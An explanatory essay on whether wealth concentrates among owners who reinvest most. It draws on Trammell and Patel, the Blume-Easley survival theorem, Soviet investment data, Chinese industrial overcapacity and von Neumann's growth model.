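# Forces that weaken selection for maximal reinvestment

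## The claim that those who reinvest most will own the most

Selection for reinvestment is the tendency of ownership to concentrate among those who spend the smallest share of the income from their wealth. The owner may be a person, a firm, a foundation or, if the law comes to permit it, an AI agent. Each owner holds productive assets, such as shares, land, factories or computers, and divides the income from them between spending and buying more assets. An owner who reinvests everything has more assets the next year than a similar owner who spends part of the income, and the gap grows each year. The claim is that, if this continues for long enough, the owner who spends nothing will own almost everything.

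Economists have held versions of this view for about a century. In 1928 Frank Ramsey conjectured that a society whose households differ in patience would end up with patient households owning all the capital and impatient ones owning none. Mitra and Sorger (2013) proved that in Ramsey's model, if nobody can borrow, the most patient household owns the entire capital stock after some finite time. In the 1950s Milton Friedman and other Chicago economists made a similar argument about firms. They argued that businesses that happen to maximize their returns gain the means to expand, while other businesses lose theirs. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) recounts the history of this argument and a later result that complicates it. In 1999 Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner showed that, under uncertainty, firms that maximize the expected discounted sum of their dividends almost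 surely fail in finite time, while firms that follow other rules have a chance of lasting. Selection therefore need not favour the behaviour that best serves a firm's owners.

Most people have lived on wages, so the growth of fortunes has been of secondary importance to them. It becomes central in an economy where machines do nearly all the work and nearly all income comes from owning them.

### The growth gap

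The reinvestment rate is the share of income from wealth that an owner puts back into productive assets. The rate of return is a year's income as a fraction of the wealth that earns it. Multiply them and the result is the speed at which the fortune grows:

growth rate of wealth = reinvestment rate × rate of return

If two owners earn the same return, their fortunes grow at different speeds only because they reinvest at different rates. The difference between the two speeds is the growth gap:

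growth gap = difference in reinvestment rates × rate of return

The ratio of the two fortunes compounds at this rate, and nothing in the arithmetic puts a ceiling on it.

Take two equal fortunes that both earn 5% a year. One belongs to a pure reinvestor, who puts back all income; the other belongs to a spender, who puts back 80%. The pure reinvestor's fortune grows at 5% and the spender's at 4%, a growth gap of one percentage point. After 100 years the ratio between them is *e* to the power 0.01 × 100, or about 2.72, and the pure reinvestor holds 2.72 parts in 3.72, which is 73% of the total. Now let both fortunes earn 50%. They grow at 50% and 40%, the gap is ten points, and the pure reinvestor reaches 73% after 10 years. (These figures assume that income compounds continuously. If it compounds once a year, the shares are about 72% and 67%.)

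For two fortunes that start equal, the split depends only on the growth gap multiplied by the time elapsed. At a 5% return, the pure reinvestor needs about 220 years to hold 90% of the total and 460 years to hold 99%, which is longer than most states have lasted. At a 50% return, the times fall to 22 and 46 years, which fit within one working life. The 50% figure is an illustration, not a forecast, but there is support for the possibility of much faster growth. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review models in which machines can build more machines without human labour, and find that this would raise the growth rate dramatically.

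The same calculation applies to head starts and lapses. If the spender begins with ten times as much, the pure reinvestor catches up after 230 years at a 5% return, or after 23 years at 50%. If the pure reinvestor's heir then spends half the fortune at once, that erases 69 years of gains on the spender at a 5% return.

### Who would inherit an automated economy

Trammell and Patel (2025), an economist and a podcaster, make the boldest recent version of the claim in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. They ask who will own the wealth once capital is abundant and machines can supply every good and service, or a close substitute for it. Inequality would stop growing, they say, only if everyone faced the same tax rate, suffered no shocks to their wealth, saved at the same rate and earned the same return. Even then, they suggest, it would settle at a Gini coefficient for income of 0.95, where 0 means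 equal incomes and 1 means that one person receives everything. The highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. They expect saving rates and returns to keep differing, so that inequality keeps rising unless governments redistribute.

On this account, the people who will own the most are those who start out richest, who are most patient or save as if they were, who invest in roughly the way that maximizes the long-run growth of wealth under risk, and who are most willing and able to commit themselves and their successors to saving and investing this way. High birthrates would not help, contrary to a common view about who inherits the future. Trusts and charitable foundations would do well if they bound themselves to spend slowly.

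Saving matters because wealth grows faster when more of the return is reinvested. If everyone earns the same return, a head start only delays the point at which a thriftier rival catches up. But Trammell and Patel argue that large fortunes earn higher returns. Some investments have fixed costs that only a large investor can spread, and many fast-growing firms stay private, where small savers can't invest in them. By their figures, private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% today. If the advantage of large fortunes lasts, a poor household that reinvests everything may never catch up with a rich one that spends a little.

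Commitment matters because ownership depends on the reinvestment rate over the whole period, including any generations that spend heavily. Past family fortunes have ended partly because an heir spent them. While wages were the main source of income, that heir could work and start again. Trammell and Patel write that once wages are a tiny part of income, neither the heir nor the heir's children could recover. They expect people to invest more in ways to constrain their successors, and they note that AI agents may be much easier to bind to a policy than people are.

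### The survival theorem

Trammell and Patel reason informally. The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley have a theorem, and it needs two terms.

A *discount factor* is the weight a person gives to next year's enjoyment relative to this year's. Someone with a discount factor of 0.95 values a pleasure a year away at 95% of the same pleasure now. A higher discount factor means more patience. Markets are *complete* if, for every event that could affect anyone's fortune, people can buy and sell a claim that pays out only if the event happens. In such markets, two people who disagree about the odds of an event can bet against each other.

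Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved that with complete markets discount factors and beliefs alone settle who survives in the long run. Starting wealth plays no part, and neither do attitudes to risk. To "vanish", in their sense, is to have one's consumption fall towards zero. Their 2008 survey gives the simplest case, in which chance picks the state of the world afresh each period with fixed odds. Each trader then has a survival index:

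survival index = log(discount factor) − error of beliefs

The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a trader's believed odds are from the true odds. It is zero for a trader whose believed odds are correct. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes.

In the special case where satisfaction grows with the logarithm of consumption, a trader with a discount factor of 0.95 consumes 5% of her wealth each period. She invests the rest, dividing it among the available claims in proportion to how likely she thinks each is to pay. When an event occurs, wealth flows to the traders who staked most on it. Patience leaves a trader with more to stake, so it can make up for less accurate beliefs, and accuracy can likewise make up for impatience. For example, a trader who thinks a fair coin lands heads 60% of the time has an error of about 0.020. With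 a discount factor of 0.98, her index is −0.041, and she drives out a rival who knows the true odds but has a discount factor of 0.95 and an index of −0.051.

In this special case the discount factor is a saving rate, measured against wealth instead of income. The spender who earns 5% on his wealth and spends a fifth of that income consumes 1% of his wealth a year, as a trader with a discount factor of about 0.99 would. A pure reinvestor would need a discount factor of one, which the theorem excludes. But Blume and Easley also report a result very close to the claim about reinvestment, for traders who follow fixed rules without maximizing anything. If one trader saves at the highest rate in the market and bets her savings according to the true odds, and nobody else's rule matches hers, she ends up with all the wealth.

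The theorem can fail when markets are incomplete. In an example by Blume and Easley, two traders buy the same asset, which doubles their money. The informed trader knows this, but the optimist believes that it triples his money, so he saves more. The informed trader would bet against the optimist's forecast, but the market offers no such bet, so she cannot profit from being right. Her share of their combined wealth falls from one half to below 2% in ten periods.

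That is evidence against the idea that markets reward accurate beliefs, but not against the claim about reinvestment, because the trader who saved most still wins. A more damaging case in the same survey shows that saving more is not always enough when traders have few assets to choose from. Pablo Beker and Subir Chattopadhyay studied a market with only money and one risky asset, and found an example in which a patient trader with correct beliefs loses everything.

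Growth raises a different problem. Blume and Easley derive the theorem for an economy whose total resources stay within fixed bounds, which hardly describes an automated economy that doubles every few years. If resources grow, the survival index gains a term equal to the growth rate multiplied by a number below one. This number is higher the more slowly extra consumption loses its appeal for the trader. Suppose it is 0 for a patient trader with a discount factor of 0.97, and 0.5 for an insatiable trader with a discount factor of 0.96. The patient trader takes over in a stagnant economy, but the insatiable one takes over once growth exceeds about 2% a year. Growth makes the future richer, so a trader whose appetite for consumption flags sees little point in saving for it, while the insatiable one goes on saving. Here too, the trader who saves more wins despite being less patient. The claim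 about reinvestment is, if anything, more robust than the theorem that people cite for it.

### Losing share and dying out

In an economy of fixed size, a trader whose share goes to zero has nothing left to live on. In a growing economy, that trader may still have enough. Much loose talk about competition depends on conflating the two cases. Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) distinguishes them by considering beings who keep up art, friendship and play while competing with others who only work and multiply. The beings who play might be outcompeted in the sense that their rivals gradually obtain what they own, until they run out of resources and become extinct. Or they might live on indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, as a steadily declining fraction of the population with an ever smaller fraction of its wealth.

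The only harm to the spender in the worked example is that his share of the total declines. With a 5% return, his fortune still grows at 4% a year. After a century he is about 55 times as rich as at the start and spends 55 times as much, although his share has fallen from 50% to 27%. The pure reinvestor is 148 times as rich but has spent nothing, so it is not obvious which of them has done better.

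Two things could turn the spender's relative loss into an absolute one. First, goods in fixed supply may become more expensive as total wealth grows; Trammell and Patel mention quadrillionaires bidding up the world's most beautiful beach. If beach prices rose as fast as the two fortunes combined, the spender could afford only about half as much beach after 100 years as he could at the start. Second, the strong could take the spender's property by force or through laws they write. Bostrom questioned whether his playful beings could in the long run stop their rivals from engulfing them and taking their property. He also considered the relative loss a disaster in itself, because the rivals would use up resources that could have gone to something worthwhile. Someone who cares mainly about how the spender lives may reject that value judgement.

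### What the claim depends on

The arithmetic behind this claim is correct, but whether it describes an economy depends on five assumptions: everyone earns the same rate of return, which does not fall; property is secure; no levy depends on the size of a holding; money spent rather than reinvested earns nothing; and strategies persist.

Those who reinvest the most may not end up owning the most if returns differ between owners. An owner who reinvests 80% of their returns and earns 6.25% grows as fast as one who reinvests everything and earns 5%. Returns do differ persistently in practice, and in the model in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), these differences produce the largest fortunes. A falling return also weakens selection between owners with fixed saving habits, because it shrinks the gap between their growth rates in proportion. Trammell and Patel accept that accumulation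 has lowered returns for as long as machines needed workers, and the economist Brian Albrecht doubts that automation would end this. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he points out that capital can grow without bound only if its return always exceeds depreciation plus whatever savers demand for waiting, however much capital accumulates. But a falling return may not protect spenders if owners adjust their saving in response. In Ramsey's model, the return falls until only the most patient household still finds saving worthwhile, and everyone else runs their capital down.

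Critics of Trammell and Patel attack the premise of secure property more than any other. The blogger thezvi, in *Dos Capital*, grants that their conclusion follows from their premises and calls it basic math, but he objects to the premises that everyone respects property claims of unlimited size and that humans remain the main owners of capital. Only the first objection threatens the claim itself, because reinvestment stops paying if nobody respects large holdings. If AI agents are allowed to own capital and reinvest more aggressively than any human, the claim still holds, but the largest owners are AIs.

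A flat tax on income from wealth lowers both owners' returns and narrows the gap between their growth rates without closing it. A tax that applies only to fortunes above a certain size can close it, which is why Trammell and Patel discuss progressive taxes on capital and minimum spending rules. The higher the return, the heavier the tax must be. If one owner reinvests everything and the other spends a fifth of their returns, an annual tax of 1% of wealth on only the first owner closes the whole gap when both earn 5%, but only a tenth of it when both earn 50%.

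The arithmetic also leaves out the later income an owner may gain by spending on skill, allies or a reputation. The spender in the example again breaks even at a return of 6.25%.

Persistence may be the hardest assumption for humans to satisfy, because they die. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020) models a market that new investors keep entering and old ones keep leaving. Selection for accurate beliefs fails there because the better forecasters die before they have had time to profit from their accuracy, and people who were right in the past set the prices. Bouché and Pakhnin's *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* finds that even if everyone lives forever, when newcomers with no wealth keep arriving, less patient owners also hold capital in one possible long-run outcome. Bostrom adds that values drift. A lineage continues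 to reinvest only if its members and their offspring don't change their minds, or if it gains as many converts as it loses.

A force that works against reinvestment can slow, cap or reverse selection, and these effects are not equally serious for the claim. It *slows* selection if the reinvestor's growth advantage shrinks but doesn't disappear. If the return in the example dropped from 5% to 2%, the gap would narrow to 0.4 points and the pure reinvestor would take 250 years instead of 100 to reach 73% of the total, but the eventual outcome would be the same. It *caps* selection if the gap closes above some size, so that a reinvestor outgrows the others until he reaches that size and then only keeps pace. It *reverses* selection if the reinvestor grows more slowly than the others. If a spender's outlays raised his own return to 7%, he would grow at 5.6% against the pure reinvestor's 5%, and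 after a century the pure reinvestor would hold 35% of the total.

A force that only slows selection matters less the faster the economy grows. If the return were 50%, a force that cut the gap between two owners' growth rates by nine tenths would still leave a gap as large as the one they have today at 5%. Some forces also depend on owners who die, workers who are scarce or households that must eat, and an economy run largely by AI agents may have few of these.

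## Soviet investment and diminishing returns to capital

The Soviet Union put a rising share of its output into investment for sixty years, and after about 1970 it got less and less growth in return. Investment took 8% of output in 1928, when the first Five Year Plan began, 22% in 1950 and 35% in 1989. Allen (2001), in *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy*, gives the growth of output and inputs, in per cent a year:

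| Period | Output | Labour | Capital | Productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1928–40 | 5.8 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 1.7 |
| 1950–60 | 5.7 | 1.2 | 9.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960–70 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 8.0 | 1.5 |
| 1970–75 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| 1975–80 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 6.8 | −0.4 |
| 1980–85 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 6.3 | −0.5 |

Productivity here means the part of output growth that extra workers, machines and land do not account for. In the early 1980s the capital stock was still growing three times as fast as output.

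The Soviet record is evidence against the assumption that the return on capital holds up however much capital a whole economy accumulates. It cannot show one owner overtaking another, because the state owned almost everything.

### Machines without workers

In 1928 the Soviet Union had few machines and a large, underemployed rural population, so new factories could hire workers from the countryside. Allen simulated the 1930s under different investment policies. If firms had hired only workers whose output covered their wages, reinvesting 7% of machinery and construction output in the industries that produced it would have raised the capital stock outside farming to 163 billion roubles in 1939, while reinvesting 23% would have raised it to 259 billion. By 1940, after about a decade at the higher rate, people would also have consumed more than at the lower rate.

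By about 1970 the spare labour had run out. The share of first-shift jobs left unfilled rose from 1% in 1960 to 12% in 1985. In the 1970s a research director at Gosplan, the state planning agency, reported that 10–12% of newly added fixed capital stood idle for lack of workers.

The effect of such a shortage depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily capital can replace labour. When the elasticity is below one, adding capital without adding labour soon raises output very little. In 1970 the economist Martin Weitzman estimated an elasticity of 0.40 for the Soviet Union. Easterly and Fischer (1995) revisited the question with more recent data in *The Soviet Economic Decline*. Their annual series for 1928 to 1987 are in the World Bank's *The Soviet Economic Decline Dataset*. They first compared countries and found that Soviet growth between 1960 and 1989 was the worst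 in the world after allowing for investment and education. They then fitted a production function, an equation relating output to capital and labour, to data for 1950 to 1987.

Saul (2017) reports in *Low elasticity of substitution or extensive growth?* that the fit gave an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor of 0.37, with productivity growing at almost the same rate in every decade. On these estimates, the whole Soviet slowdown came from a fall in the marginal product of capital, the extra output from one more unit of capital. Japan and South Korea had also increased capital faster than output. Easterly and Fischer concluded that doing so hurt the Soviet Union more because its machines were poorer substitutes for its workers.

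A simple production function shows how steep the fall can be. Give capital (K) and labour (L) equal weights:

output = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity

The marginal product of capital is then ½ × (output/K)^(1/elasticity). (At an elasticity of exactly one, output becomes the square root of K × L.) Start with one unit of each, hold labour fixed and add capital:

| Elasticity | Marginal product at the start | Capital doubled | Capital quadrupled |
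|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Perfect substitutes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At an elasticity of 0.4, quadrupling capital raises output by only 47%, and no amount of capital can raise it by more than 59%. Accumulating capital even reduces its owners' combined income, which drops from 0.50 to 0.34 when they double their capital.

### Machines in the wrong places

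Estimates of the Soviet elasticity vary widely. Beare (2008), in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, found a simple error in Easterly and Fischer's econometrics. According to Saul, their equation made the level of productivity jump between decades, when only its growth rate should have changed. Beare's correction raised the estimated elasticity to 0.75, with a much wider margin of error, and showed productivity growth falling from decade to decade. Easterly and Fischer (2008), in *Reply to Brendan Beare*, accepted the criticism but reported that a modified model still gave a low elasticity. Estimates also depend on the data. Saul's replications gave about 0.37 with the CIA's figures and 0.69 with output and labour figures from the Conference Board, an American research group. Nakamura (2015), in *Productivity versus elasticity*, estimated the elasticity at about 0.25 and also found that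 productivity growth was declining.

Allen put Weitzman's elasticity and the investment rates of the time into a standard growth model and reproduced Soviet output per head in 1989 to within 10%. The close fit rightly did not persuade him, since Weitzman had estimated the elasticity from Soviet data. Allen calls the low elasticity an illusion. Fitting a production function to data reveals the technology only if firms avoid using more capital than they need, and Soviet firms had little reason to economize. A wasted machine and a machine without an operator look the same in the national totals because both add to capital without adding to output.

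Comparisons between industries are more informative. Between 1965 and 1975, electricity generation more than doubled its capital, and its output grew slightly faster. Between 1975 and 1985, the ferrous metals industry, which includes steel, increased its capital by 55% and its workforce by 9%, but its output by only 10%. Allen attributes this to planners' switch from building new steel mills to refitting old ones on cramped sites, where extra capacity cost 55% more. Plants in the Russian Republic that were refitted in the early 1970s took on 18% more workers, although refitting should save labour. Bad investment therefore helped cause the labour shortage that supposedly explains the slowdown. In the oil industry, as drilling moved deeper into Siberia, capital grew to 2.4 times its 1975 level by 1985, while productivity fell by 21%.

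Allen also blames the arms race for drawing researchers and equipment away from civilian industry. He calculates that if this diversion explains the drop in productivity growth, it accounts for over half of the slowdown. Easterly and Fischer, however, found only a modest effect of defence spending.

Japan raised its investment from 17% of output in 1950 to 38% in 1989 and ended up with almost twice as much capital per head as the Soviet Union. Its output per head rose from two thirds of the Soviet level to two and a half times the Soviet level. This comparison shows that heavy investment need not end in stagnation, but it cannot settle the dispute, since Easterly and Fischer agree that machines replaced workers more easily in Japan.

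Estimates for single industries give Allen some support. Bairam (1991), in *Elasticity of Substitution, Technical Progress and Returns to Scale*, studied five branches of Soviet industry and found that an elasticity of one fitted all but food processing. For the whole economy, however, Bairam (1990), in *Capital-Labour Substitution and Slowdown in Soviet Economic Growth*, found an elasticity that was below one and falling quickly. If most branches could replace workers with machines fairly easily, their technology is unlikely to be the main reason the whole economy could not. The evidence favours Allen, though the shortage of workers was real and Nakamura may well be right that low substitutability and failing productivity both contributed.

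Which explanation is right matters for competition between owners, because a rival who avoids an investor's bad decisions will outgrow him, whereas a shortage of workers lowers the return for everyone.

### A falling return and the division of wealth

When the return falls equally for all owners, the spender never gets ahead of the reinvestor. In the earlier example, the reinvestor puts back everything and the spender puts back 80%. If each starts with half of all capital and both earn its marginal product, the reinvestor at first grows 10 percentage points faster. At an elasticity of 0.4, its lead in growth shrinks to 3.4 points once total capital has doubled and to 0.8 points once it has quadrupled.

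The reinvestor may, however, gain too slowly for it to matter. If machines never wear out, he holds 73% of the total after 10 years when capital and labour are perfect substitutes, after about 39 years at an elasticity of substitution of one, and after about 28,000 years at 0.4. If 5% of the machines wear out each year, he never reaches 73% at an elasticity of 0.4. The return after replacing worn-out machines falls towards zero, both fortunes stop growing, and his share settles at about 57%. The objection from diminishing returns is therefore strong wherever labour is as hard to replace as the lower Soviet estimates imply. Even then, the spender's share stops falling only if he spends no more than his net income. If he spends 1% of his wealth every year whatever it earns, his share keeps falling even when the return is zero.

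Whatever the elasticity, the largest fortune is capped only if its owner's return falls as his own holdings grow. If everyone else earns 5%, the pure reinvestor stops gaining on the spender once his holdings are large enough to reduce his own return to 4%. There is some reason to expect such a fall, because a large owner bears more of the harm from his own investment. At an elasticity of 0.4, someone who owned all the capital and doubled it would cut his own income by about a third, whereas the harm from a small owner's investment falls almost entirely on other people. A very large owner who cared about his income would therefore stop investing. A pure reinvestor would continue, but his return would fall along with everyone else's.

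The limited evidence on large funds points the other way. Trammell and Patel cite the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that America's largest university endowments earned unusually high returns between 1980 and 2010, and that returns rose with the size of the endowment. Piketty attributes this to larger funds' ability to hire better managers and their wider choice of investments. Even the largest endowment is tiny beside the world's capital, so his finding doesn't show how someone who owned a tenth of that capital would fare. Trammell and Patel think AI might narrow large funds' advantage by making it cheaper to pool small savings and to value obscure firms, but they doubt the advantage will disappear.

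### Robots that need no workers

Trammell and Patel compare extra capital to a third hammer, which is less useful than the first two to people with only two hands. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust evidence that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. Full automation would change this, because a new robot would not need a worker to operate it. Robots would stay useful as their number grew, provided that someone wanted what they made. The economy would move towards the bottom row of the table above, where the return stays at 0.50 however much capital there is and the reinvestor needs 10 years instead of 28,000.

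Albrecht finds it plausible that AI will make it much easier to substitute capital for labor. If the elasticity of substitution is above one, the return on capital never falls below some minimum, but capital grows without limit only if that minimum exceeds his threshold of depreciation plus the reward for waiting. For advanced AI hardware, he suggests depreciation of 30% a year, mostly from obsolescence, and a reward of 3%, so the minimum return would have to exceed 33% a year.

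The production function above shows how this could stop accumulation. At an elasticity of two, the floor is 25%. The return falls to 33% when capital has grown about tenfold, and nobody who demands the 3% reward will add to it after that. Capital then receives about three quarters of all income, and workers receive the rest. Albrecht complains that Trammell and Patel skip this possibility when they go from easy substitution to an economy in which labour earns next to nothing. He expects the economy to spend a long time in this intermediate state even if it is heading for the one they describe.

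His argument is good against the prediction that labour's share of income will fall to zero, but weaker against the claim about who will own the capital. When accumulation stops in his model, capital still earns the 3–5% a year that savers demand, after losses. The most patient owner would still buy out the others, as in Ramsey's model, but at roughly today's pace rather than that of an economy that doubles every few years.

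### Land that nobody can manufacture

Robots would still need land, energy and ore. Soviet mining shows how returns fall when these run short. Between 1977 and 1982, the rock that miners had to remove for each ton of commercial iron ore rose from 5 tons to 8. Soviet planners insisted on self-sufficiency, while Japan avoided the problem by importing cheap ore, an option the world as a whole does not have.

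Trammell and Patel estimate that resources have so far earned about 5% of world income, though the share would be much higher if it included urban land. They expect it to approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories ever fill the planet, but think it may stay low for a long time before then.

Expanding into space would postpone the limit but not remove it. Bostrom observes that even if humanity spread in all directions at the speed of light, the rate at which it gained resources would grow only with the square of time. Total resources would grow with the cube, increasing eightfold between year 100 and year 200, while a fortune compounding continuously at 5% would increase 148-fold. Bostrom was comparing resources with population, but the same mismatch applies to anything that compounds.

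When resources are scarce, machines earn a lower return and the owners of the resources earn more. That need not hurt reinvestors, who can buy the scarce land and pay any taxes on it. Outside investors already put money into resources on a large scale. Trammell and Patel cite Piketty's figure that foreigners own about half of South Africa's resources. An owner who invested only in robots and not in land could lose badly, but a reinvestor has no reason to do that.

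Land favours the spender in one respect that machines do not, because a reinvestor can build more machines without anyone's consent but can get more land only if somebody sells. A family that spends all its rent but never sells keeps its share of the land for as long as its title is secure, however much its neighbours save. If it sells 1% of its remaining land each year to pay for a better life, it will have lost half in about 70 years.

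## Chinese overcapacity and the need for buyers

A factory earns nothing if nobody buys what it makes. Reinvestors buy factories instead of consumer goods, so an economy where they own most of the wealth might run short of customers. Reinvestment would then be profitable only while other people kept spending, and it would become less profitable as more people did it.

China is a good place to test this objection because it invests an unusually large share of its output. The share peaked at 46.6% of GDP in 2011, according to CEIC's data series *China Investment*. The IMF's *People's Republic of China 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026) estimates it at 38.8% for 2025 and projects 38.4% for 2026. Household consumption was only 40.1% of GDP in 2025, according to an IMF estimate in China Daily's *Global entities hail nation's consumption-led growth* (2026). The median among the mostly rich countries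 of the OECD is well above 50%.

China's output grew by 5% in 2025 despite low consumption, partly because foreigners bought some of what it produced. By the IMF's figures, China saved 42.1% of its GDP that year and invested most of it at home. The remainder, 3.3% of GDP, matched its surplus with the rest of the world. The world as a whole cannot make up for low consumption this way because it has no foreign buyers.

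### Falling prices and loss-making factories

Prices give the objection more support. The IMF's broadest measure of Chinese prices fell in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Producer prices, which factories charge for their goods, fell by 2.6% in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's factory-gate price decline further narrows in December* (2026). By October 2026 they were 5.7% higher than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *China's PPI rises 5.7 pct in October* (2026), but higher energy prices explain much of the recent rise. Six industries tied to oil, gas and coal accounted for more than 80% of October's monthly increase, according to Xinhua's *China's PPI continues monthly rise on higher energy prices* (2026), while car prices merely stopped falling after three months of declines. 祝's *11月制造业PMI微升，基础原材料价格快速下降* (2026) reports that a survey index of factories' selling prices fell by 5.4 points to 46.3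 in November. A reading below 50 means prices are falling.

Solar manufacturing shows how badly a crowded industry can do. The table gives the net profits of two of the largest firms, in billions of yuan. The 2026 figures come from Xiao (2026), *Top Chinese PV players' combined deficit tops RMB10 billion in H1 2026*, and the earlier ones from pv magazine's *Chinese PV Industry Brief* (2026). The figures for 2025 and 2026 are the companies' own forecasts.

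| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longi | 10.75 | −8.62 | −6.0 to −6.5 | −3.4 to −3.8 |
| Tongwei | 13.58 | −7.04 | −9 to −10 | −4.8 to −5.4 |

More than 90% of major Chinese solar manufacturers are losing money, even though panel prices have risen by 10–30% since 2025, according to pv magazine's *Over 90% of China's solar supply chain is reporting losses, says IEA* (2026). China itself installed 54% less solar capacity in the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Hammer's *54 Prozent weniger Zubau* (2026). In August, stocks of polysilicon, the raw material for most panels, were large enough to supply the world's silicon wafer producers for more than six months.

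Chinese officials call this kind of destructive price competition "involution" and have been campaigning against it. At the start of 2026 the finance ministry announced that it would cut and then abolish tax rebates on exported panels and batteries, and the authorities opened an inquiry into competition among food-delivery platforms, according to 陳 (2026), in *產能治理有成！穩增長遇上「反內卷」中國經濟雙輪驅動物價回暖*. Although officials want higher prices, the market regulator also summoned solar firms to warn them against raising prices by agreement.

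The results so far are modest. Jinko Holdings (2026), the parent of another large panel maker, reported a gross margin of 12.3% for the third quarter, up from 7.3% a year earlier, and cut its net loss from 750 million yuan to 170 million. Hammer reports that analysts at Citi credit the efforts to limit production and price wars, but the latest losses of four leading firms still total 4.63 billion yuan. JA Solar, another panel maker, partly blames the end of the export rebates for its losses. Car makers have not recovered either. Their profits fell steeply in the first ten months of 2026, according to City News Service's *China's Industrial Profits Jump 16 Percent in First 10 Months* (2026). The IMF's directors welcomed the campaign but asked for stronger incentives to stop local governments from overinvesting, the measure that would reduce the number of factories.

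Yet total industrial profits rose by 16% over those ten months. Firms that sell equipment to other investors are thriving, while those that sell to households are struggling. Profits doubled in electronics and fell by 52.4% in furniture, according to Reuters' *China industrial profit growth hits 5-month high as recovery remains uneven*. Global Times' *China's industrial profit growth hits five-month high as high-tech manufacturing leads gains* (2026) reports that computer manufacturers' profits rose by 410%, and attributes much of the boom to AI data centre construction.

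### Machines that make machines

Economists argued more than a century ago about whether an economy could continue like this indefinitely. In 1905 Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky imagined that machines had replaced every worker except one, who set them all in motion to make more machines and whatever the capitalists wished to consume. He argued that consumption could shrink while output grew, as long as industries expanded in the right proportions. Steelmakers would sell to machine builders, who would sell to mines and steelworks. He blamed slumps on errors of proportion, such as too many steelworks for the number of machine shops.

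The Marxist Rosa Luxemburg thought this absurd. In *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913) she replied that no capitalist had reason to build machines merely so that other capitalists could build more machines. Somebody had to want the final product, but workers could not afford it and capitalists were choosing not to consume it. She concluded that capitalism survived by selling to people outside it, such as peasants and the inhabitants of colonies, and would break down when it ran out of them.

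In 1967 the Polish economist Michał Kalecki found a mistake on each side. Tugan-Baranovsky had shown that such an expansion was possible, but not that capitalists would undertake it. If all firms expanded together, they would keep one another busy with orders. But each firm decides alone and may wait for orders that never come. Luxemburg rightly doubted that investment would happen automatically, but she was wrong to think that only outside buyers could sustain it.

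The mathematician John von Neumann had by then proved that the expansion was possible. In his growth model, published in 1937, a process turns fixed amounts of some goods into fixed amounts of others a year later. The goods that workers need to live count as inputs, like fuel. Owners consume nothing and reinvest everything. Von Neumann looked for a growth factor, an interest factor and a set of prices that satisfy two conditions:

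for every good: total output ≥ growth factor × total input

for every process: value of output ≤ interest factor × value of inputs

The first condition requires this year's output to cover next year's larger needs. If output of a good exceeds those needs, its price is zero. The second condition rules out profits above the rate of interest, and owners shut any process that earns less. Von Neumann proved that, under mild assumptions, a solution exists and the growth factor equals the interest factor.

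Suppose an economy has only one good, a machine. Each machine becomes 1.2 machines after a year, counting what remains of the original, so a hundred machines become 120 after one year, 144 after two and 619 after ten. If a machine always costs $1,000 and the interest rate is 20%, someone who borrows $1,000 to buy one has 1.2 machines a year later, sells them for $1,200 and repays the loan exactly. People buy each machine because it will produce others that people will also buy. The owners of the first hundred machines earn $20,000 in the first year and spend it all on the 20 additional machines, so none remain unsold.

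A spender also starts with 100 machines but consumes a fifth of his income each year, by trading machines for pleasures or breaking them up for parts. After ten years he has 441 machines, while the reinvestor has 619 without having sold anything to a consumer.

Von Neumann's result shows that self-sustaining reinvestment is logically possible, but leaves open whether anyone would want to keep reinvesting this way. A human investor may value machines only for the consumer goods they will eventually produce. That investor can wait a long time, but will stop building machines if the goods seem unlikely ever to sell. An AI agent instructed to enlarge its holdings would have a motive to keep building even then, which Luxemburg could not find in capitalists.

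The objection therefore needs a further premise. Investors may ultimately want revenue from consumers but doubt that it will come. Owners may have all the goods they want and leave their income idle instead of buying machines. Or prices and interest rates may adjust too slowly to put idle factories back to work.

The last of these fits Chinese solar manufacturing best. A solar panel is a machine, and most of its buyers are investing in electricity production. Xiao reports that Longi blamed the drop in new installations on limited grid capacity and a rush to install panels before a 2025 deadline. China had built too many panel factories for its power lines, the kind of disproportion Tugan-Baranovsky described. In von Neumann's model, the surplus panels would be free and the factories would close. Many Chinese factories have instead stayed open at a loss. The IMF attributes the excess supply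 in some export industries to state-led, debt-financed investment and industrial policy. It attributes weak household demand, a separate problem, largely to the property slump.

### Owners who have enough

The most explicit recent model of how automation could shrink an economy centers on satiated owners. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas begins with an island where ten owners each want ten fish and ten coconuts a day. Once machines do all the fishing and coconut picking, the island's hundred workers earn nothing, so they buy nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 units a day, but the owners want only 200.

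Imas then builds a model in which spending determines output:

output = baseline spending ÷ (1 − share of extra income that people spend)

Before automation, wages make up 60% of income. Workers spend 90% of any extra income and owners spend 20%, so the average across all income is 62%. People also spend 38 regardless of income, so output is 38 ÷ (1 − 0.62) = 100. Automation cuts wages to 5% of income, which lowers the average to 23.5%. Prices drop by 30%, but baseline spending rises only to 40 because people already have most of what they want. Output falls to 40 ÷ (1 − 0.235), or about 52.

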